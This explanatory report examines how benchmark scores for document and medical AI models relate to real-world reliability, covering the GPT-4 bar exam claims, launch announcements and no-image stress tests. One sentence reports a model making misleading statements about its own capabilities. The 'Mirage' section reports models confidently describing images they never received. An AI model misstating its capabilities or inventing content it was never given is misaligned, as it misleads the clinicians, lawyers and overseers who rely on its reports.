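# Benchmark scores and the reliability of AI models in law, finance and healthcare

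## What do document benchmarks measure, and what would reliability mean?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images as well as text, so it can work from scanned pages, tables and charts. One of its main uses is document question answering, in which someone supplies a document, often a long PDF, and asks a question that the model should answer from that document. Researchers compare how well models do this using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

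*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 questions from the data company Surge AI, includes a human resources question that asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, in order. The PDF has a table that runs over several pages. A reader has to collect the rows, sort them by announcement date, and notice a footnote that changes Mastercard's date and so removes it from the first five. Most of the models tested never used the footnote and returned a fluent list in the wrong order. A person could not tell from the list alone that it was wrong.

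Earlier document tests often scored an answer by how closely its wording overlapped with a reference answer. Under that rule, an incorrect list of names can score fairly well if most of the names match. Garre and colleagues instead had experts write yes/no criteria for each question. Accuracy, the usual headline figure, is the share of benchmark questions answered correctly, so it always depends on how someone chose to define a correct answer.

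### From single pages to files of hundreds of pages

Document question answering began with single pages. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) collected 50,000 questions on more than 12,000 page images, and people answered 94.36% of them correctly. The pages were business papers, including letters, faxes, and reports with tables and charts (*ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering*, 2021). Later tests used longer files. *XL-DocBench* (2026), from a team at Wuhan University and Microsoft, gives average lengths of 8.3 pages for MP-DocVQA in 2022, 47.5 for MMLongBench-Doc in 2024, 85.6 for LongDocURL in 2025, and 297.1 for XL-DocBench itself, whose longest question spans 2,303 pages. The later sets also have fewer questions. MMLongBench-Doc, for example, has 1,082 questions on 135 PDFs, according to *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026).

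The amount of evidence needed to answer a question has grown little, from one page in DocVQA to an average of 2.3 pages in XL-DocBench. So the newer tests require models to find the evidence as well as read it. But Garre and colleagues found that length was a poor predictor of which items models would miss, and several of their hardest items are one-line questions about a single table or figure.

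### Accuracy, reliability and construct validity

Reliability is how dependably a system does a job correctly across repeated runs, varied inputs and real cases, including how well it can indicate when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing to define four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means that the same question about the same file gets the same answer each time. Robustness means that the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased or a date format changes. Predictability means that the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures have limited consequences.

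Accuracy can stay fixed while these vary. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* on that task, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. Suppose two systems are both 90% accurate on a set of contract questions. One gets nine questions in ten right on every run and always misses the tenth; its consistency is 1. The other has a 90% chance on every question, every time; its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A law firm can learn which questions defeat the consistent system and keep those for a person. With the erratic one it has to check everything. (A system that failed every task on every run would also get a consistency of 1, so the measure supplements accuracy and cannot replace it.)

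Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen faster. They tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, so the findings apply to document reading only by analogy. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between reliability and accuracy.

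Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence no longer supports the claim once the model, the prompt or the document collection changes materially. "Reliable for contracts" meets none of these requirements, because it leaves open which contracts and which version of the model are meant, and whether a missed exclusion counts as a failure or a minor flaw. Pan and colleagues also count abstention (declining to answer because the material does not support an answer) as a success when the support really is missing.

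Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Many tests with "finance" or "legal" in their names are weak in this respect. Garre and colleagues point out that nearly all the chart, table and specialist benchmarks give the model cleaned input, either extracted text or a single table. A good score on such a test is evidence that the model can reason over a clean table, but not that it can find that table in a scanned filing and keep its columns aligned.

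The problem goes well beyond document tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Later benchmarks, including GDP.pdf, are partly a response to this kind of criticism.

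### Why law, finance and healthcare

Annual reports, regulations and clinical guidelines run to hundreds or thousands of pages, as *XL-DocBench* notes, and decisions in law, finance and healthcare depend on definitions, footnotes and special cases scattered through them. A mistake often harms someone other than the person reading the document. Professionals also have to be able to show which page a conclusion came from.

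The errors that Garre and colleagues catalogue are a particular problem for this kind of work. In financial filings, models took values from the adjacent column. In legal documents, they cited real clauses that did not govern the question. One healthcare item concerns the gene *TNXB* and the Ehlers–Danlos syndromes, a family of connective-tissue disorders. The review article in the PDF links the gene to one subtype and states that the hypermobile subtype has no diagnostic genetic marker. Models that answered incorrectly typically presented *TNXB* as a marker for the hypermobile subtype. A clinician who accepted that answer would wrongly rely on a genetic test to diagnose that subtype.

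All of these answers contain real numbers, clauses or genes, so to spot the error, the user has to do roughly the same reading they hoped to avoid.

### The misreading

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce *DocScope*, a benchmark of 1,124 questions on 273 long PDFs. In a note on broader impacts, they say that systems whose answers people can audit could benefit education, law, finance, healthcare and public administration, which they describe as high-risk, document-intensive fields. They also warn of harm if people take benchmark gains as proof that current multimodal models "can be fully and reliably applied to real-world decision-making".

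The warning is one sentence in an appendix and does not name anyone who has made the mistake. *XL-DocBench* similarly cautions that high performance on it does not show that a model is safe for legal, medical or financial work. Both cautions come from people with good reason to want their benchmarks taken seriously. Neither denies that higher scores are evidence of something, but much else must be true before a score can support the words "proof" and "fully".

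### Five steps from a score to a decision

Anyone who moves from a benchmark score to relying on a model for real decisions accepts five claims along the way.

1. The model got the items right. The score measures this claim directly, though only as well as the scoring rule and the answer key allow. Adjudicators for DocScope revised the answers to 48 of about 1,300 draft questions, so even a carefully prepared key starts out with errors in it.

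2. It did so by reading the document. A model can also reach a right answer from general knowledge, from hints in the question's wording, or from contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in its training data. The XL-DocBench team gave each draft question to a judge without any document and threw out those it could still answer; no other filter removed as many. Feng and colleagues go further and require an evidence chain, meaning the pages, regions and facts that support the answer, and even the best model on this measure supplied a complete chain for only 29% of its correct answers.

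3. It would do so every time. Garre and colleagues separate a ceiling question, how hard a task a model can manage, from a floor question, what people can count on it to get right on every occasion. Most headline scores are averages, which leave the floor out of sight; pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, comes closer to it.

4. It would do so on this organisation's documents. For DocScope, Feng and colleagues kept English files of 35 to 100 pages and removed low-resolution scans and overly specialised material. That is reasonable when building a test, but a hospital cannot discard its bad scans. Real archives also hold several versions of the same lease or policy. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), none of five recent benchmarks places the right document among the related but wrong ones that a search tool would bring up, while keeping the effects of length and format apart.

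5. Decisions made with it would be good enough. Here the model is one part of a larger arrangement of software and people. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it; no single part seems to have failed. The arrangement can also work the other way, with a careful reviewer catching what the model missed. Either way, "good enough" needs a standard, and a high rank does not supply one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

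A benchmark score is direct evidence for only one of these claims, that the model got the items right. The others may well be true of a particular system doing a particular job, but they need separate evidence, even when the score is high. For example, a model that reads every test file perfectly may still make mistakes in an archive with six versions of each contract.

### What a benchmark does show

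Differences between models are informative when the models answer the same questions under the same scoring rule. The best score on GDP.pdf in July 2026 was 30.7%, counting only answers that met every required criterion. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard has since listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 35%. In a separate run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Gemini 4 Neon ranks first at 33.4%. Newer models answer more of these hard professional questions than models from a few months earlier, which is real progress on the task being tested.

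Small gaps between scores are weaker evidence that one model is better than another. With 100 items, each item counts for one percentage point, and the top two models in July scored 30.7% and 29.8%, a gap of less than one item. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A model's score is harder to interpret than its rank, because the score depends heavily on how the test's makers chose the questions. Garre and colleagues included a question only if at least two leading models had failed it badly. The XL-DocBench team cut 2,104 verified questions to 1,519, partly by removing easier ones. A score of 35% on GDP.pdf therefore does not mean that a model gets 65% of ordinary office questions wrong, nor would 95% on an easy test mean that it gets only 5% wrong. The score also depends on the scoring rule. In an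 earlier round by Surge AI, GPT-5.5 scored 25% when an answer had to meet every criterion, and about 77% when answers earned credit for each criterion they met.

People who maintain rankings address the first of these problems by changing the tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its main index because the best models had saturated it, and added GDP.pdf, which contains 4,592 pages of PDFs. Such changes keep the index useful for telling models apart, but they also mean that a model's score can fall between editions when the model hasn't changed. This makes the score poorly suited to certifying that a model is fit for use.

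A poor result can still count against using a model. Garre and colleagues conclude that the July scores, which ran from 2% to 30.7%, do not support unsupervised use. Because they selected hard items, that conclusion is weaker for routine lookups in a single clear table. The selection matters much less for documents in which a footnote, an exclusion or an amendment decides the answer, as is often the case in leases, insurance policies and clinical guidelines.

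## Why are higher scores taken as proof of reliability?

In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. This may have been the most publicized result of the launch. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but the episode remains an unusually well-documented case of people using a test score to make claims about professional competence.

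### The bar exam claim

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. One of the researchers who ran the exam worked at the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), announced that an AI program could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The exam consists of multiple-choice questions and essays, so the release had already extended the claim from passing an exam to doing legal work. The ABA Journal, a professional magazine for lawyers, reported the percentile in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

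Nobody publishes official percentiles for the bar exam, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. The closest match Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* was a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. On the state's July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

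Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Official data give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and Martínez assumed the same mean for the essays, for a total of 287.6. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate with the formula σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the pass mark, μ the mean and *z* the standard score for the share of candidates who fail. On these assumptions, about 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298.

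To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This removes about 31% of the distribution. GPT-4 beats 62% of the full distribution, so it beats (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or roughly 45%, of those who remain, though the paper's abstract gives 48%. On the essays alone, it beats about 15% of this group.

The original researchers reject this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez closely reproduced their multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 getting 75.6% right, against 75.7% in the original study. The essay marks are less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report using an official marking scheme, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own scores are unknown.

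Even on Martínez's figures, GPT-4 was a huge advance. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 ranked at about the 2nd percentile, and GPT-4, one generation later, ranked somewhat above the middle. OpenAI was right that the model had improved a great deal, but Martínez disputes how good it had become.

### Why a pass tells less about a model than about a person

Someone who can answer 200 hard legal questions from memory has usually picked up many other abilities, such as reading a contract to the end or noticing that a page is missing. Examiners can therefore test a few abilities and presume the rest. That presumption is much weaker for a model, whose results can be uneven in ways that would be odd in a person. The same table lists GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on the bar exam and between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition. Martínez points out that it also ranked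 between the 14th and 44th percentiles on an English language and composition exam, although half of the bar exam is essay writing.

Test conditions also differ for people and models. People take the bar exam without books, while a model has absorbed so much text in training that, as Martínez puts it, it effectively takes the exam "open-book". It may even have seen the questions. *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that OpenAI checked for this by also scoring the model without the questions it had seen in training and reporting the lower of the two scores. *Caveat Lector* (2024) objects that outsiders could not judge the result without knowing the training data.

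A model's score also depends on how the tester words the instructions. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice section twice, first with only a request to answer the question, then with detailed instructions and worked examples. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed the exam. Unlike a human candidate, who gets one score from the exam, a model has a range of possible scores, and the tester has some choice over which one to report.

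Human exams are also built around human limits. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good result would not predict how well a language model handles larger ones. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different wordings, because people don't need that check, but a small change in wording can change a model's answer.

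The bar exam is an imperfect measure of human lawyers' competence too. It covers general legal principles but not the law of any particular state, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are not part of lawyers' daily work. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that by April 2024 the New York State Bar Association had run a course on whether GPT-4's result indicated competence as a lawyer, so at least some of the profession had begun to question that inference.

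### One number for many behaviours

Rankings reduce a model's performance on many tasks to a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's newest general model 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, first out of 74 models and well above the median of 40. This ranking is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a different model, Gemini 4 Neon, scores highest in the firm's run of GDP.pdf, the part of the index closest to document work.

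In *XL-DocBench*, GPT-5.4, working inside a search system called MDocAgent, got 35.0% of all questions right, while GPT-5.2, reading the extracted text of each document, got 30.9%. But when the documents didn't contain the answer, GPT-5.4 with MDocAgent correctly declined only 22.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.2. A law firm worried about invented answers might well prefer GPT-5.2 despite its lower overall score.

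The scoring rule matters as much as the mix of questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks. Under all-pass grading, which counts an answer only if it meets every required criterion, the same answers scored 42.9%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will think much better of the model.

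Models that do better on one test tend to do better on many, largely because they are bigger, so it is sensible to treat one score as a guide to others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Psychologists have statistical methods for finding the abilities behind people's test scores. When Kearns applied one of these to language models, the dominant factor seemed to reflect mainly model size. A second method, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than existing approaches. A careful combination of many benchmarks can therefore be more informative than any single one, but it still predicts only performance on other benchmarks.

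### Names that promise more than the tests contain

Kearns also remarks on the dramatic names of some benchmarks, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*. More modest wording can mislead too. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Hebbia's Finance Benchmark "for senior-level reasoning". The phrase brings to mind a senior analyst, but the passage gives the model's rank without its score. *Legal Research Bench* has "end-to-end reliability" in its subtitle. Its grading is strict, but Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they ran each model only once per question, so their results don't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again.

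The review by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on how often benchmarks fall short of measuring what they are said to measure. The team began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and searched titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189. A language model screened out most of these, and human reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. They then answered 21 questions about each article, covering its definition of the ability being tested, the source of its tasks, its scoring method and its conclusions.

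Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example. In 61.2% of cases, the ability had several parts, which a single score combines. 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their questions from data that was easy to get. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that someone considering a model for work would most want.

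These counts involve a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including many of the tests in launch announcements.

Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but it is a problem when people describe a good score as evidence of "logical reasoning", which covers far more than the test does.

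### Who reports the scores

Companies that sell AI have an incentive to publish their best results, and they sometimes help produce them. The bar exam study had two co-authors who worked for Casetext, a legal technology company that used the study to promote CoCounsel, its product that ran on GPT-4. Competition adds to this incentive. In December 2025, as rivals gained on it, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fortune (2025) reported GPT-5.2's strong performance on a benchmark of professional tasks that included law, accounting and finance.

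Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, wrote a test called the Legal Agent Benchmark. In June 2026 it announced that Claude Fable 5 had achieved the highest score yet on the test, and it offered its customers early access to the model, according to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch*. The score was 13.3%, compared with 10.4% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, in a table that CodingFleet compiled from Anthropic's announcement. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's technical document for the model, gives 16.91% for the benchmark's full public set and 92.0% for the average share of criteria met. An advertisement could truthfully use "highest yet", "17%" or "92%". Harvey deserves credit for writing a hard test and grading it strictly, and its knowledge of legal work may help it write a realistic one. But it also profits when lawyers are impressed by the models it sells.

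OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 with numbers that The Next Web (2026) called striking. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as a "major advance" for health, science and mathematics. The model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, up from 60.5% for the previous model. Another AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the scores for answer length, so 63.4% is not the share of medical questions that Astra answered correctly.

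For legal work, the page quotes Niko Grupen, a Harvey researcher and the first-named author of the company's benchmark, who compares Astra's approach to a discerning lawyer's. The trading firm Jane Street reports a clear step forward in "trading intuition", but neither testimonial includes a figure.

OpenAI notes under its tables that each score is the best the model achieved at any effort setting, and that the ordinary version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output. This caveat is useful because a clinic that uses a cheaper setting may get worse answers than the tables suggest, but it doesn't address whether the model is fit for clinical or legal use. OpenAI also reports that the model's misleading statements about its own capabilities fell from 12.2% to 4.2% on an internal test. This figure is closer to a measure of reliability than most others on the page, though it does not concern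 documents.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the model with "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends it for technical work in fields including finance, "where judgment and accuracy matter most". The benchmark table on that page has no row labelled finance, law or medicine. On business workflows, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. Here too the caveat is about test conditions. The scores come from the highest effort setting unless otherwise noted in the table, and the methods are in a separate document.

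### Gains and levels

Launch announcements usually compare a new model with the one before it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the error rate falls from 30% to 21%. The new model makes 30% fewer errors (9/30) but still gets about one answer in five wrong. In general, a rise from *a* to *b* removes a fraction (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the failures and leaves a failure rate of 1 − *b*. The table applies this to the Legal Agent Benchmark result above and to Fable 5.2's score on Chartography, a chart-reading test, treating each score as the share of tasks passed.

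| Comparison | Earlier score | Later score | Failures removed | Tasks still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 79% | 30% | 21% |
| Chartography, Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 44.8% | 73.4% | 52% | 26.6% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 3% | 86.7% |

Fable 5.2 made about half as many mistakes on charts as the model before it, a large improvement for two versions released within months of each other. An analyst who relied on it without checking would still get a wrong reading from more than one chart in four, if the charts were as hard as those in the test. On the legal test, the share of tasks completed rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. An advertisement could call this a 28% increase in completed tasks, although failures fell by only 3%.

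Someone choosing between two models needs to know how much more accurate one is than the other, but someone deciding whether a person should check the answers needs to know how accurate the model is. An improvement in accuracy can even lead to more mistakes in total if it encourages people to use the model more. A firm that asks a model with 70% accuracy 1,000 questions gets about 300 wrong answers. If the firm upgrades to a model with 79% accuracy and asks 2,000 questions, it gets about 420.

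### Warnings far from the headline figure

People who build benchmarks often warn against reading too much into them, but they tend to put the warning far from the scores. *XL-DocBench* discusses using language models in compliance, clinical and financial work in its abstract. It explains in Appendix D that the benchmark is for evaluating systems, not for making medical, legal or financial decisions, and cautions about high scores only in Appendix E.

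In an ethics statement after the conclusion, Drozdov and colleagues warn that the benchmark is "not a certification of fitness for deployment" and say that a licensed attorney should review a model's output before anyone relies on it. They are particularly worried about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, because a fluent, well-organised answer can look authoritative even when its main legal conclusion is wrong.

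The abstract of *XL-DocBench* says that current systems still struggle, and Drozdov and colleagues call legal agents "far from reliable" in theirs. These statements describe low scores and will go out of date when the scores rise. Even if a model reaches 90% on either test, the warning at the back of the paper, that a high score does not establish fitness for use, will still apply. Press releases and rankings that copy only the score omit that warning.

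### How readers interpret scores

These examples show people misreading scores in what they write, but they are weaker evidence of what a lawyer, a clinician or a hospital's purchasing department concludes from a score. Martínez argues that inflated estimates may lead lawyers and the public to rely on AI tools when they shouldn't, so that lawyers serve their clients badly and people without lawyers represent themselves poorly. Kearns similarly warns that mistaken estimates of ability could harm patients if hospitals adopt systems too early. Both arguments are plausible, but neither author tested how readers respond to a score.

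Readers may trust high scores less than headlines encourage them to. Researchers could test this by showing groups of lawyers the same result in different forms, such as "highest score yet", 92% of criteria met or 17% of tasks fully completed, and asking each group how many of the model's answers they would check before sending them to a client.

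## Can a model score well without using the image?

A high score on a visual benchmark is evidence that a model can read scans, charts or X-rays only if it needed them to answer the questions. Researchers can check this by rerunning the benchmark with the images removed. If accuracy drops to the level of guessing, the questions require the images. If accuracy barely changes, even a very high score is poor evidence that the model can read images.

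Most published tests of this kind use medical questions. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint from Microsoft Research (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), reports the fullest set, with six stress tests on six models. Topol (2026), a co-author, announced on 26 June that *Nature Medicine* had published what appears to be a later version. The figures below come from the preprint.

### Taking the image away

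The main questions were multiple-choice and came from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. GPT-5 answered 80.9% of 743 NEJM questions correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On 1,141 JAMA questions, its accuracy fell less, from 86.6% to 82.9%.

Without the images, GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 66.9% to 37.3% on the NEJM questions but only from 69.9% to 68.9% on the JAMA ones. The same model seems to depend heavily on images in one test and hardly at all in the other, so much of the difference must come from the questions. The three board-certified clinicians who rated each benchmark for Gu and colleagues judged that JAMA's questions require considerable reasoning but that the text alone is mostly enough to solve them.

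A patient's age, symptoms and history often point to a diagnosis before anyone looks at a scan. Good doctors use that information, so a high no-image score on JAMA is not a problem in itself. But citing a JAMA score as evidence that a model can interpret medical images is misleading.

Gu and colleagues tested models on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image. The text may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so case histories explain much less of the scores than in the previous test. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also scored about 37% without them. The researchers suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in such quizzes, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are online.

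GPT-4o had the lowest score on the test without the images, 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer, but a clinic would want a model to decline if it had not received the scan. The prompts also told the models to reply only with one of the options, so a model that followed this instruction could not point out that the image was missing. The test therefore shows that models can guess well, but not that they would fail to notice a missing image in ordinary use.

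### Changing the options or the picture

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options on the same 175 questions. GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that it relied partly on the position of the options. This is weak evidence, because the fall amounts to ten questions. With images, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the shuffle, which they attribute to chance or to less interference from the wrong options. Another model, o4-mini, had the same no-image score before and after.

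Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. As Gu and colleagues swapped them one by one for irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily, reaching 20.0% when all four had been replaced. The original options must have contained clues, perhaps because the correct diagnosis was the most familiar of five related diseases. With images, the same change raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, since a model given a picture of a rash can easily rule out a broken wrist. In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". This would have been a sensible choice without the image, but four of the five models tested chose the listed correct answer more often than before.

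For 40 further NEJM questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on learned pairings of images and answers than on interpreting the picture. They acknowledge that the new images may simply have been harder to read. Testing doctors on the altered questions would help show whether that explains the drop.

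The same results also show that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and that answer could be correct for only one of them, so its accuracies on the two versions could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have got both versions right on at least 35% of the questions. GPT-4o's add up to only 78%, which is possible whether or not it used the images.

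In the last stress test, asking models to reason step by step on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Gu and colleagues read the explanations and found correct answers based on features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and then argued confidently from the mistake. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a well-argued explanation whether the model used the image.

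Newer models still did better under these conditions. On the 175 questions that need the image, accuracy with the image rose from 46.3% for GPT-4o to 66.3% for GPT-5, and on the swapped images it rose from 41.7% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues accept these as real but modest gains in ability.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) examines a related behaviour. It calls an answer a "mirage" if it describes, with no sign of doubt, an image the model never received. To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Nobody had told them to choose from a list of options, so forced choice cannot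 explain this result.

Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a structured report and found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate. One model identified the tissue on a non-existent slide as kidney, and another identified the tissue on the same slide as heart muscle. The examples closest to document work came from a request to transcribe a handwritten note. Gemini 3 Pro produced a reminder to check the expiry date on some milk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough".

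Instructions that testers commonly add made the models more likely to describe images they had not been given. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described missing images 90–100% of the time. The ordinary chat versions noticed the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed most of that advantage. Software that passes files to a model can add such a line automatically, so a failed upload in a hospital or law firm could produce a fluent report on a file the model never received. In 200 repetitions for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro invented illnesses much more often than normal results, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

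### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

This ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, so random guessing would score 50%. If a model scored 70% with the images and guessed without them, the ratio would be 71%. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies, giving (*a*₀ − *c*)/(*a*₁ − *c*), where *a*₀ is accuracy without images and *a*₁ is accuracy with them. The table shows this measure for three of the Stanford benchmarks and for the 175 questions from Gu and colleagues.

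| Model and questions | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5, NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |

Correcting for guessing makes the effect smaller, but GPT-5.1 still got about half of its above-chance score without the images. This is particularly surprising for MMMU-Pro, which had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

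Questions that don't need the image may remain in benchmarks partly because benchmark makers often look for them by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending GPT-5.1 the same questions without mentioning the missing image. The model did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. They infer that it otherwise uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess, although they did not examine its internal workings. Whatever the cause, a filter that relies on asking a model to guess will miss many questions that don't need the image.

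To test how well a model could score using such patterns alone, the Stanford team took a text-only version of Qwen2.5 and trained it on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models. On test questions that the benchmark's makers had held back, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

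The small model had learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. It had not simply memorised the answers, because the test questions were private and the original Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark. The radiologists presumably had not studied 100,000 such questions, so the comparison shows nothing about who is better at reading X-rays. It does show that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays, which undermines any claim to have beaten radiologists on this test.

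### What a no-image test cannot establish

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who suspects pneumonia from a cough and a fever will still look at the X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy, because an answer alone does not show whether the image contributed to it. Asadi and colleagues likewise do not claim that models never use images.

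The proposed B-Clean filter is meant to make comparisons between models fairer. It deletes every question that any of the competing models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses account for a good part of this. On a test with five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently at random would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and the filter would delete all of those.

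The filter also tends to leave questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA, below the chance level of 20%, even though it had the images. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating these figures as absolute measures of ability. The figures are useful for comparing the models that took part. GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro but was one point behind on the filtered version.

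### Questions the model may have seen before

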